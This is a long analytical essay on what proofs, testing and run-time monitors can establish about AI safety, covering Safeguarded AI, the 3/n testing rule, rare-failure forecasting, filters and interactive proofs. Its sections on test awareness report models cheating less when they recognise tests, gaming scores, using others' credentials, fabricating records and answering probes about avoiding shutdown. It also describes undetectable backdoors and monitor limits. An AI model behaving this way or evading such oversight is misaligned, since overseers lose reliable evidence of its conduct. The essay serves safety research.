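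Young's theorem is that if something outside the system settles what counts as harm, I(O;I) is always less than H(O), so some uncertainty H(O|I) always remains. The proof assumes that O, being external, contains information that I lacks. But this is the same as assuming that H(O|I) is above zero, which is what the theorem was supposed to prove.

Defining O externally doesn't guarantee that the premise is true, either. Suppose the law defines a harmful DNA order as one that matches a government list. The government alone then decides O. But if the company's controller contains a full copy of the list, I determines O exactly and H(O|I) is zero. The theorem therefore reduces to the claim that a specification is incomplete whenever it leaves something out.

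A small calculation also shows why an incomplete specification can still be safe. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 orders are harmful, so H(O) is 1 bit. Rule A refuses 400 of the harmful orders and accepts everything else. Every order it refuses is harmful, so no uncertainty remains about those. Of the 600 orders it accepts, 100 are harmful, so each has a one-in-six chance of being harmful, which gives an entropy of 0.65 bits. Averaged over all 1,000 orders, the remaining uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.65 = 0.39 bits, so rule A supplies 0.61 of the 1 bit.

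Rule B refuses all 500 harmful orders and 100 harmless ones. It also supplies 0.61 bits, because swapping "harmful" and "harmless" doesn't change the calculation. Young calls I(O;I)/H(O) the safety-capability ratio and treats a lower value as more dangerous. Both rules score 0.61, but rule A lets 100 harmful orders through and rule B lets through none. Rule B is like a sound but incomplete verifier. Its specification leaves some uncertainty about harm, and the only errors this causes are refusals of 100 harmless orders.

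Young suggests measuring H(O) by how much people disagree about what is harmful, but disagreement is a different quantity. Because half of the 1,000 orders are harmful, H(O) is 1 bit even if everyone agrees on which ones.

Disagreement about what counts as harm is the more serious problem, and it can be shown without a theorem. One of Young's examples is a medical system that must choose between treating one severely injured patient and five moderately injured ones. If people can't agree on which choice does less harm, there may be no single O for a specification to match. Someone has to pick a definition of harm before anyone can prove its absence, and people who reject that definition have little reason to be reassured by the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally have society settle such questions through collective deliberation.

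### Cheaper proofs and ARIA's change of plan

AI has become much better at finding proofs. Tegmark and Omohundro report that one system proved 56.5% of the theorems in a large formal library in 2020 and another proved 82.6% in 2022. In November 2025, *Nature* published work on an AI that writes formal proofs for problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad.

This could greatly reduce the work in projects like seL4, where specialists spent years finding the proof. It doesn't help much with deciding what to prove. Nora Ammann, who directs a British research programme on this subject, writes in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* that getting the specification and assumptions right for a real system "remains genuinely hard".

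Weak specifications may become a bigger risk when proofs are easy to produce. An AI that writes both the specification and the proof can choose a specification that is easy to satisfy. For instance, it could leave out the rule that a sorting program must keep every item, and a person would have to notice the omission.

AI can help people notice such things. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using it to criticise specifications and to find cases that two candidate versions treat differently. In the DNA example, an AI might find an order that rule A accepts and rule B refuses. The company would then know which question it had overlooked, but someone would still have to determine whether the order was dangerous.

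Ammann's programme, Safeguarded AI, belongs to the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) and has £59 million in funding. It began in 2024 under David Dalrymple, first author on *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, with a plan close to that paper's. The plan was to demonstrate AI working in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, to help build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, 2025) describes two of the nine teams working on applications, one of which planned to coordinate millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on Britain's power grid.

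The plan has since changed a great deal. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the agency cancelled an £18 million competition to develop specialised AI for the programme because he expected fast-improving general-purpose models to gain many of the same abilities anyway. ARIA then dropped the planned second phase of physical applications in favour of cybersecurity, but let the existing teams finish their work. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme will end in late 2027.

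ARIA has moved from power grids to software, citing the speed of AI progress and the lack of international agreement. Critics of world models might see this as a retreat, since specifications are easier to write for software, but ARIA hasn't reported that proofs about physical systems failed, and it still aims to return to such systems as its tools improve. For now, it has given up trying to put powerful AI behind a verified gatekeeper. It now mainly wants to use AI to build software that attackers can't break, such as a verified firewall for power and water systems.

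Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* notice offers £2.5 million to £3.5 million to each team that builds such software. The next deadline is 31 October 2026. ARIA requires the teams to state their assumptions and the kinds of attack they have considered, and to provide proofs that a machine can check. It will also pay a separate team to try to break each verified system.

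## What can testing from outside establish?

Testing requires much less than proof. Testers give a system an input, look at what it does and decide whether that was harmful, so they don't need a world model or a definition of harm that covers every case in advance. They also don't need the weights, and they can test a network of any size. But they see how the system behaves only on the inputs they try, and anything they conclude about other inputs depends on how they chose the ones they tried.

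### The arithmetic of clean tests

After n tests without a failure, testers can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For the bank's chatbot, 1,000 clean tests gave a limit of 0.3%. The rule works because, when the failure rate p is small, the chance of seeing no failure in n tests, (1 − p)^n, is close to e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about 3.

After 3,000 clean tests, the limit on the failure rate is 1 in 1,000. A service that handles a billion requests a day could stay within that limit and still fail a million times a day. To bring the limit down to one failure a day, testers would need three billion clean tests, as many requests as the service receives in three days. Raising the confidence level to 99% has a much smaller effect, increasing the number of tests needed from 3 billion to 4.6 billion.

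The formula doesn't include the number of possible inputs or the number of weights, so sampling is practical for language models that no exact verifier can handle. The number of samples needed depends on how rare a failure has to be. A failure rate of up to 1 in 1,000 may be good enough for clumsy translations, but not for instructions that help somebody build a weapon.

The 95% means that a system with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would pass all 3,000 tests only 5% of the time. A company that tried 20 such systems should expect one to pass. If a model fails one test and its developers fix that failure, they need new inputs to test it again. Passing the same 3,000 wouldn't justify the 1 in 1,000 limit, because they have adjusted the model to those inputs. Without the fix, one failure in 3,000 would have supported a limit of about 1 in 630.

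### Tests that resemble real use

The 3/n rule assumes that test inputs come from the same distribution as inputs in real use. OpenAI paused internal use of a new model for long tasks after several incidents, and in July 2026 it advised that tests should match both the mix and the length of real runs. A test that ends after ten steps can't reveal a failure that tends to happen at step 500.

Even a perfectly representative sample can miss the rare failures that people most want to know about. If one request in 100,000 comes from a skilled attacker, a service with a billion requests a day faces 10,000 attacks daily. A random sample of 3,000 requests will probably contain none of them. The limit of 1 in 1,000 would be correct even if every attack succeeded.

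Testers therefore also write their own attacks, which is called red-teaming. This is a better way to find failures, but the results can no longer be used to set an upper limit on the failure rate in real use. At most, the 3/n rule applies to further attacks drawn from the same source as the testers' own, and real attackers may try different kinds of attack.

### Can two systems pass every test and still differ?

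In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal states the limits of testing as an impossibility theorem and illustrates it with a simple system. The system takes a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x is above a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. It counts as aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95% of the range, which means θ is at most 0.05.

A system with threshold 0.04 is therefore aligned, and one with threshold 0.06 is not. They behave differently only when x is between 0.04 and 0.06. A tester who tries no value in that interval gets the same answers from both and must give them the same verdict. Certifying both would be unsound, and rejecting both would be incomplete.

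More generally, n test points divide the range into n + 1 gaps, at least one of which covers 1/(n + 1) of the range or more. Suppose the boundary between aligned and misaligned thresholds lies in the middle of that gap. The tester can't distinguish the aligned thresholds in the gap from the misaligned ones, so a sound tester must reject them all. It therefore wrongly rejects aligned thresholds covering at least 1/(2(n + 1)) of the range. In Agarwal's example, a tester who tries 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 has to reject every aligned system with a threshold above 0.

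Agarwal combines this theorem with the NP-hardness of exact checks to derive a trilemma: no verifier can be all of sound, complete and tractable. Giving up any one makes the other two possible. For example, a program that approves everything is complete and tractable.

However, the nine tests fail only because none of them is at x = 0.05, where the specification puts the boundary. A tester can try that point. If the output is 1, the threshold is below 0.05 and the system is aligned. If it is 0, the threshold is 0.05 or higher. This one test gives the right verdict for every system except the one whose threshold is exactly 0.05. Agarwal's bound depends on the boundary being placed after the tester has chosen the test points, but a real tester would read the specification first.

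The bound also assumes that the tester fixes all the test points in advance. If the tester can choose each point after seeing the previous answer, each test can halve the range of possible thresholds, and nine tests will locate θ to within 1/512 of the original range. Agarwal's formula gives a minimum error of 1/20 for nine points fixed in advance.

A more important problem is that the proof covers only verifiers that query the system, although Agarwal defines a verifier as a procedure that takes the system itself as input. In the example, θ is the system's single weight, so anyone who can read it can compare it with 0.05 and check the system for every input at once.

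The trilemma still holds despite this objection because it follows from NP-hardness alone. As long as NP-complete problems have no fast solution, NP-hardness also limits verifiers that read the weights. But Agarwal claims the two barriers are independent, so the second would remain even if somebody found a fast method for NP-complete problems. That is wrong for anyone who has the weights, because they could use such a method to check a ReLU network exactly and quickly.

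The theorem does apply to people who can only ask questions. For any finite set of prompts they give a language model, some other possible model would answer them all identically but misbehave on other prompts. Random testing can still put an upper limit, with some confidence, on how often a model misbehaves. In the threshold example, each random test has a 2% chance of landing between 0.04 and 0.06, so 150 tests will tell the two systems apart with 95% probability, in line with the 3/n rule.

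### Forecasting rare failures from common ones

Testers can sometimes do better than 3/n by getting more information from each test than a pass or fail. Jones, Tong and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, developed a way to do this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025).

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a request 999 times may comply the next time. Jones and colleagues call the chance of a harmful answer the request's elicitation probability. If this probability is one in a thousand for one request and one in a billion for another, the model will almost certainly pass a single test of each. Testers can tell the two apart by repeating each request many times. It takes less computation to choose one harmful answer in advance and calculate how likely the model is to produce it, but testers then need access to the probabilities the model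 gives each word.

Jones and colleagues found that when the highest elicitation probability is expressed as 1 in 10^k, k usually shrinks by about the same factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose the most dangerous of 100 requests produces a harmful answer once in 10^6 attempts, and the most dangerous of 1,000 does so once in 10^4. Here k falls from 6 to 4, a factor of two-thirds. If the trend continues, k will be about 2.7 for 10,000 requests and 1.8 for 100,000. A developer who tested 1,000 requests without seeing a harmful answer should then expect at least one of 100,000 requests to produce one about once in 60 attempts.

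The trend has some basis in extreme value theory, the statistics of extremes such as record floods. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a big sample follow one of three patterns, whatever the rest of the sample looks like. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution, and fit it to the ten highest probabilities in the test set.

In Jones and colleagues' main experiment, an AI model wrote 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers used between 100 and 1,000 of the requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the real figure 72% of the time, but some were far off, and the average error was a factor of about 50. Fitting a bell curve to all the test requests did worse, with an average error of a factor of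 about 250. It also underestimated the danger in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method.

In a smaller experiment that was closer to real misuse, Jones and colleagues sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for key information, rather than calculating the probability of one fixed answer. Their forecasts of whether any request would succeed in more than half of its attempts were right 75% of the time.

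The researchers also tried the method on misaligned actions. They wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions for an assistant and gave it multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying its own weights. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 5 percentage points on average. The error was 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the test set had made the misaligned answer the more likely one.

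Small probabilities also add up. If a million people each send a request with a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer, the chance that at least one person gets one is 63%. Jones and colleagues found that this combined risk could be high even when no single request produced harmful answers often.

Like the 3/n rule, the method assumes that tests and real use come from the same distribution. It also assumes that the trend continues. Jones and colleagues checked the trend for deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test set, but a company that goes from 1,000 tests to a billion requests would rely on it across a factor of a million. The researchers expect the trend to hold, but warn that attackers may change their requests in response to the model.

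A forecast can miss failures that don't follow a trend. If a model misbehaves only when it receives a secret password, ordinary requests may all have elicitation probabilities near zero, and the forecast will be wrongly reassuring. In theory, somebody who controls the training can use cryptography to plant a behaviour that no efficient test from outside will find, and *The Alignment Trap* (2025) argues that later alignment work can't reliably remove it either. Methods that estimate the probability of rare events from the model's weights try to depend less on finding the right input.

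### When a model can tell that it is being tested

Testing a system on a random sample of inputs is informative only if the system behaves the same way in tests as in use. A model that recognises tests could behave well in all of them and badly elsewhere, so passing any number of tests would not establish an upper limit on its failure rate in use.

If a model recognises only some tests, the others still provide evidence about its behaviour in real use. Suppose it recognises 90% of tests, never fails those, and treats the rest as real use. Then only 300 of 3,000 tests without a failure count, and the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. This limit assumes that those 300 tests are typical of real use, which they may not be.

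In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked whether each came from a test. Their main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition would score 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones.

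These scores measure how well a model can tell tests from real use when asked, not whether it considers the question unprompted or acts on the answer. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on recognition if the model answers honestly, an assumption they haven't tested. The scores also depend on where the transcripts come from. In one experiment, every model judged conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 most like real use, so a different mixture of transcripts can change which model seems best at spotting tests.

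In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, provided evidence that recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo's head, Hobbhahn (2025), reported a test-awareness rate of 20.6% for an experimental model, compared with 1–2% for the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Covert harmful behaviour became more common when researchers removed this awareness and rarer when they added it. Awareness rates vary a great deal between tests. Li and colleagues cite other work from Apollo in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being tested in up to a third of runs.

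Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reported that Chinese models had gone from showing almost no test awareness to showing nearly as much as American models within a few months.

Test awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares a test of whether agents respect warnings with similar situations in real use. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the real cases came from anonymised logs of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six models did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. They mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of the test cases, but also in 5% to 24% of the real ones.

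The models' behavior depended on what they thought the test was for. They respected the warning 61% of the time when they guessed correctly, but only 23% of the time when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in their data, presumably because they took a genuine warning for a trick. In a further experiment, Hsu and Arnesen found that telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference, while telling it the right or wrong purpose moved the results substantially, in opposite directions. Hsu and Arnesen match tests to real cases only approximately, but the experiment doesn't depend on that matching.

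At least one newer model may react to a smaller hint. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when an added line said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days, its author calls the findings very tentative, and the main result comes from one rather obvious trap.

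A bad result is therefore more informative than a good one. The testing company Gray Swan measured how often models exploit flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so 62.8% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 0.8%. Gemini clearly does this in some circumstances, but Astra may rarely do it or may have recognised the tests. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, records more signs of test awareness in that model than in GPT-6 Astra.

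Developers can try to make tests more realistic, for example by replaying real conversations with a new model. But the simulated replies from websites and other tools can contain inconsistencies, and according to Infobae, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) acknowledges that models may notice them. Newer models may also recognize as artificial a setting that seemed real to earlier ones. OpenAI also uses AI agents with large computing budgets to search for failures. These agents have caught models using other people's credentials and fabricating records. This kind of search is a good way to discover problems, but finding none doesn't establish a failure rate, because the situations the agents test aren't a representative sample of real use.

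### What outside evaluators get to see

Outside evaluators depend on the developer for access. Casper and colleagues observed in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that most audits of leading models had relied only on asking the model questions and reading its answers. They argued that auditors with access to the weights could mount stronger attacks, study the model's internal activity and retrain it to bring out hidden abilities. They also wanted auditors to see the developer's documents, training data and internal test results, to help them decide where to look.

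Later arrangements were only partial. In summer 2025, OpenAI (2025) and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, but only on models already public. In September 2026, Amodei proposed in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators should work inside AI companies. He committed Anthropic to this, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

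Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from November 2026, describes a plan for the nonprofit's staff to spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, examining how well its internal tests detect deception, manipulation and the exploitation of flawed scoring. They will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and to the models' unedited written reasoning. They can also see selected tests, safety documents and many transcripts from earlier training and test runs.

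This should help detect test awareness, because a model's written reasoning sometimes reveals that it suspects a test. It's less clear whether Transluce could repeat Hsu and Arnesen's comparison, since the published list of materials doesn't include records of real use. The list also doesn't mention weights or internal activity. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce stresses that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

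OpenAI also approves the staff who take part and can ask for non-public information to be removed from the report. Transluce accepts no payment, keeps editorial control and will disclose which requests OpenAI refused. It can't publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings, while everyone else will have to rely on Transluce's account of whether the restrictions affected its conclusions.

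## What can an outside watcher guarantee while the system runs?

A run-time monitor checks each output or action as it occurs, so unlike a set of tests, it covers inputs that no tester thought of. It also doesn't have to solve the halting problem. A monitor that stops any program that is about to call HarmHumans makes HaltHarm harmless, whether or not the program T inside it ever halts.

### What a monitor can enforce

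Computer scientists distinguish two basic kinds of requirement on a running program. A safety property requires that nothing bad ever happens. A run that violates it does so within a finite time, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. No finite run can violate it, because the good thing could still happen later.

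Suppose a bank uses a software agent to handle complaints. "The agent never sends a message after opening a customer's file" is a safety property. "Every complaint eventually gets a reply" is a liveness property, because even after a year of silence the agent could reply tomorrow. "Every complaint gets a reply within 30 days" is a safety property, because a later reply can't undo a missed deadline.

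Schneider proved in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that a monitor which can only watch a program and halt it can enforce only safety properties. To enforce a rule, the monitor must halt, after finitely many steps, every run that would break it. Because the monitor can base its decision only on those steps, it would also halt every other run that begins the same way. If one of those runs would have obeyed the rule, the monitor has stopped a legitimate run. It can avoid this only if every violation has a point after which no continuation could obey the rule, which is the definition of a safety property.

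A monitor for the rule about messages needs just two states. It starts in the first and moves to the second when the agent opens a file. From then on, it halts the agent whenever the agent is about to send a message. No monitor of this kind can guarantee replies. In Schneider's example, a seller has taken a customer's money. A monitor can prevent the seller's program from doing anything else before it delivers, but it can't make the program deliver.

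A monitor also can't enforce some safety properties, such as a rule that every complaint be answered within 30 days. It can halt the agent on day 30, but it can't stop time from passing, so an open complaint will still be unanswered on day 31.

Other requirements concern how a system's possible runs compare with one another. Suppose the bank's chatbot replies "I can't discuss that" only about customers who are in debt. The reply contains no secret, but it reveals the debt to anyone who knows how the chatbot answers about other customers. A monitor can't find this leak in one conversation, because the leak is a difference between that conversation and others that might have taken place. Schneider notes that monitors can prevent such leaks only by enforcing a stricter rule. For example, the bank could stop the chatbot from reading debt records, though this would also block some harmless uses.

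A monitor that can hold actions back and add its own can enforce more rules than one that can only halt the agent. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker's *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005) requires a monitor to be sound, meaning that everything it lets through obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that it doesn't change the meaning of runs that already obey the rule. Suppose every payment must have a matching log entry, which the agent writes afterwards. A monitor that can only halt the agent must either forbid all payments or risk one without an entry. A monitor that can hold actions back can delay the payment until the agent writes the entry, then release both.

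A monitor can hold back an action while it decides whether to allow it, but only if the action can wait. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor can't hold back an email until after the program has read the reply.

All these results assume that the monitor receives every relevant action and can stop the program, and that the program cannot interfere with the monitor. The rule about messages also requires someone to list every way the agent could send one. Schneider warns that some of these may be buried deep inside the system.

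### A filter with a proof

Melo and colleagues apply the same idea to a model that produces one output at a time. Their filter uses a judge J, a program that approves or rejects an output o for a given input i. Every input must also have a fallback that J approves, such as "I can't help with that". The filter runs the model on i to get o and then runs J on the pair. If J approves, the filter releases o, and otherwise it releases the fallback.

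If the model and the judge always finish, the filter is sound, meaning that it releases only outputs the judge has approved, whether the model's output o or a fallback. It is also transparent, meaning that it changes nothing if the model already complies with the judge's rule on every input. The proof makes no assumption about how the model works, so it covers a language model of any size.

The filter is consistent with Rice's theorem because it produces a second system that complies whether or not the model does, so it doesn't need to decide whether the model complies. It also takes much less computation than an exhaustive check, because it runs the judge once for each actual output instead of once for each possible input.

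The requirement that the model always halt, which Melo and colleagues stress, matters less for preventing harm than they suggest. If the model runs forever, the filter releases nothing, including anything the judge would reject. The user just never gets an answer, which is a failure of liveness. A time limit solves this if the filter has an approved fallback to release when time runs out.

### Where the guarantee stops

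The proof guarantees only that outputs meet the judge's rule, which is as hard to write as any other specification of harm. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that writing this rule is the main practical difficulty.

Whether an answer leads to harm can depend on later events. Großmann gives the example of an AI system that helps a drug company improve how two proteins bind. If a new disease later emerges that relies on similar binding, the same knowledge might help somebody do harm. A judge that assessed the answer when the system gave it could not have taken the new disease into account.

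Harm can also build up over many steps that each look harmless. If a judge approves any payment up to £1,000, an agent could make 50 payments of £900 in an afternoon and spend £45,000. A daily limit is also a safety property, and a monitor that keeps a running total can enforce it, but only if somebody thought in advance to include one. Two agents with separate monitors, each enforcing a daily limit of £5,000, can together spend £10,000. A joint limit requires a monitor that receives records of both agents' payments. Großmann argues more generally that systems which each behave as intended can still cause harm through their interactions.

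The judge can also make mistakes, especially if it is a trained network. Melo and colleagues compare their judge to Constitutional Classifiers, trained filters that block harmful outputs, but note that learned methods lack provable guarantees. If a model produces 100 harmful outputs a day and the judge misses 1% of them, about one a day reaches a user. Nobody can prove that miss rate, so developers have to estimate it from tests, and the guarantee for the whole system is no stronger than those tests allow.

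A better judge might not always be practical either. Großmann cites a 2026 proof by Ball and colleagues that, for some language models, no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. Ball and colleagues also found settings in which filtering outputs takes too much computation. The filter's proof still holds there, but a judge fast enough to use would have to make mistakes.

Some monitors also read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but OpenAI stated in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become harder to monitor.

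### Checking what one could not have found

Checking an answer can be far easier than finding it. It takes some work to find two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 is correct. A judge of difficult answers therefore may not need as much ability as the model that produced them, contrary to the assumption behind the regress of supervisors.

Proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in 1997, applies this to software. As Schneider describes it, a supplier sends a program with a proof that the program obeys some rule, such as never touching memory outside its own area. The recipient runs a small checker on the proof before starting the program, and then needs no monitor for that rule. As with Lean's kernel, the recipient doesn't have to trust whoever supplied the proof.

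*A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) compares a written proof to a book because the reader can't ask it questions. This limits the use of written proofs for safety claims. One bad input is enough to show that a network breaks a rule, but there is no known kind of written proof that is always short and shows that no input breaks the rule. If the verifier can ask the prover random questions, however, a short conversation is enough to check the claim.

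Such a conversation is called an interactive proof, an idea Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced in 1985. A powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker verifier that a claim is true. Completeness now means that an honest prover can convince the verifier of any true claim, with high probability. Soundness means that no prover, however powerful, can convince the verifier of a false claim except with some small probability, called the soundness error.

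*Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs* (Carlson, 2021) illustrates interactive proofs with a colour-blind verifier and a prover who says that two wallets have different colours. The verifier hides the wallets behind her back, swaps them or not at random, and asks the prover which is which. A bluffing prover has a 50% chance of being right each time, so the chance of passing 20 rounds is less than one in a million. A prover who passes them all therefore convinces the verifier that the colours differ, even though she can't see the difference.

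### A sum-check with numbers

The sum-check protocol lets a verifier confirm the total of a formula over a huge number of cases without going through them all. For example, suppose a machine has three switches, x, y and z, each equal to 1 when on and 0 when off. One rule says x and y must not both be on, and another says y and z must not both be on. The formula g(x, y, z) = xy + yz counts the broken rules in any setting, and its total over all eight settings is 4. If the machine were safe in every setting, the total would be 0.

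The prover claims that the total is 4, and the verifier wants to check this while calculating g only once. Both work with remainders after division by the prime number 101. The verifier puts values such as 5 into the formula, even though no switch can be set to 5.

1. The prover sends a formula for the total over y and z, leaving x open: 2x + 1. The verifier puts in 0 and 1 and gets 1 + 3 = 4, which matches the claim. The verifier then picks a random value, x = 5, which turns the claim into 2 × 5 + 1 = 11.
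2. With x fixed at 5, the prover sends the total over z, leaving y open: 11y. The verifier checks that 0 + 11 = 11 and picks y = 3, so the claim becomes 33.
3. With y fixed at 3 as well, the prover sends 15 + 3z. The verifier checks that 15 + 18 = 33 and picks z = 8, so the claim becomes 39.
4. The verifier calculates g(5, 3, 8) = 15 + 24 = 39. This matches, so the verifier accepts.

Suppose a dishonest prover claims that the total is 0, meaning that the machine is safe. The true formula, 2x + 1, would fail the first check, so the prover must send a different one, such as 0 for every x. Two different straight-line formulas agree at one value at most. These two agree only at x = 50, where 2x + 1 is 101, which leaves remainder 0 when divided by 101. If the verifier picks any other value, the prover must defend another false total in the next round. At x = 5, for example, that total is 0 when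 the true figure is 11.

The prover avoids detection only if one of the three random picks lands on a value where the false and true formulas agree. The chance is at most 3 in 101, or about 3%, and running the protocol twice brings it below 0.1%. The verifier has to pick each value after receiving the formula, since a prover who knew the value in advance could choose a false formula that matches the true one there.

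The 3% is the chance that a false claim is accepted, which is different from the chance that an accepted claim is false. Carlson also makes this distinction.

Anyone could work out the total directly for rules this simple, but the protocol also works for much more complicated formulas. With 300 switches, there are about 2×10^90 settings. The verifier would need 300 rounds and one calculation of g, using a prime of about 100 digits so that no violation count above zero could leave the remainder 0. For a formula of moderate size, the verifier would then accept a false claim with a probability below 1 in 10^90. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) gives a computer-checked proof of the protocol's security.

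### Must a supervisor match what it supervises?

The sum-check protocol is a counterexample to the claim that every supervisor must match the system it supervises. It is sound even against provers with unlimited computing power, and the verifier needs only simple arithmetic and random numbers. It also addresses Melo and colleagues' worry that checking would need ever larger computers.

Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that a weak verifier can in this way check the answer to any yes-or-no question that a computer can answer with a reasonable (polynomial) amount of memory, however long the computer takes. With two provers, the verifier can check even more, because it can compare their answers, as a detective does with two suspects. *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) explains that the verifier's work then grows far more slowly than the computation it checks, so a fast verifier can check exponentially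 long computations.

But an interactive proof needs an exact claim. The verifier in the example could check that no setting breaks the two rules because somebody had written the rules as a formula. Carlson proposes interactive proofs as a general method for making advanced AI safe, but the plan begins with identifying a property such as agreement with human values and finding a mathematical representation of it. Carlson concedes that the field has no precise definition of safety.

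It also needs a prover able to produce the proof, so a safe system that can't produce one gets no certificate. In step 1, the prover had to add up g over every setting of y and z. For 300 switches and a complicated formula, every known method could take an impossibly long time. The exact check of a large network would face the same problem, since the protocol moves the hard computation to the prover without making it easier.

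### Models that prove their own answers

Proving that a single answer is correct is usually much more practical than proving something about every input. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) describes how to train a model to give an answer and then prove to a fixed, hand-written verifier that the answer is right.

The test task is to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers up to 10,000. For 252 and 198, it is 18. A short proof is two more numbers, 4 and −5. Because 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18, any number that divides both 252 and 198 must also divide 18, so it can't be larger than 18. The verifier only has to check that the equation is correct and that 18 divides both numbers. A model that answered 9 couldn't supply such a proof, because adding whole-number multiples of 252 and 198 always gives a multiple of 18.

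An ordinary small transformer gave the right answer 99.8% of the time but produced no proofs. Amit and colleagues then trained the model on records of successful exchanges with the verifier, after which it proved 60.3% of its answers. Further training that rewarded the model when the verifier accepted raised this to 78.3%. The model proved the most answers, 96.0%, when the records also included intermediate steps of the calculation, though its share of correct answers fell slightly to 98.6%.

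A filter that used this verifier would release about 960 of every 1,000 answers, all of them correct. It would hold back 14 wrong answers and 26 correct ones that the model failed to prove. The 96% release rate is an average and could fall if users asked about other kinds of numbers, but the verifier would still reject every wrong answer. Amit and colleagues leave open which tasks allow proofs of this kind, and harm lacks the exact definition that greatest common divisors have.

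*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) studies verifiers that are trained networks. In one example, a weak, trusted model queries a stronger one to check whether some code does what a plain-language description asks. The description does not have to be in a formal language, but the verifier has to learn from labelled examples. Even if training reduces the verifier's average error, the stronger model might still mislead it about particular pieces of code. Reducing its worst-case error would be safer, but developers can measure that error only on the examples they have.

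Hammond and Adam-Day also show that training the two networks against each other doesn't necessarily produce a valid proof system. In an earlier design, where the prover sends one message and the verifier decides, the kind of equilibrium that training aims for is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid system. Their own protocols allow several rounds of questions, which in theory lets the prover prove every claim covered by Shamir's theorem, rather than only those with short written proofs. They also report encouraging results from Kirchner and colleagues, whose verifier became harder to fool over several rounds of training. Those results are evidence about the attacks that were tried, whereas Amit and colleagues' guarantee covers every possible prover.

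### Debate and human judgement

For many tasks, the only standard is human judgement. The sum-check can't use it directly, because the verifier has to calculate the formula at values like x = 5. A lawyer can say whether a contract clause is sound, but not what the verdict would be if the answer to a yes-or-no question were 5.

In 2018 Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a way round this. Two AI systems defend opposing answers and a person decides who is right. If one system wrongly says that a contract with 10,000 clauses is sound, the other can point to a bad clause, and the person has to read only that one. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras later proved a version of this for debaters with realistic computing power. According to Hammond and Adam-Day's summary, under suitable assumptions a debate can check any computation that runs in polynomial time, and the number of human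 judgements doesn't grow with its length.

Experiments have been less impressive so far. According to Hammond and Adam-Day, Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that judges did better with a debate than with a single AI adviser, but only slightly better than with no help. Those debaters had not been trained to debate. Arnesen and colleagues found that training debaters made judges more accurate, but they tested only question answering.

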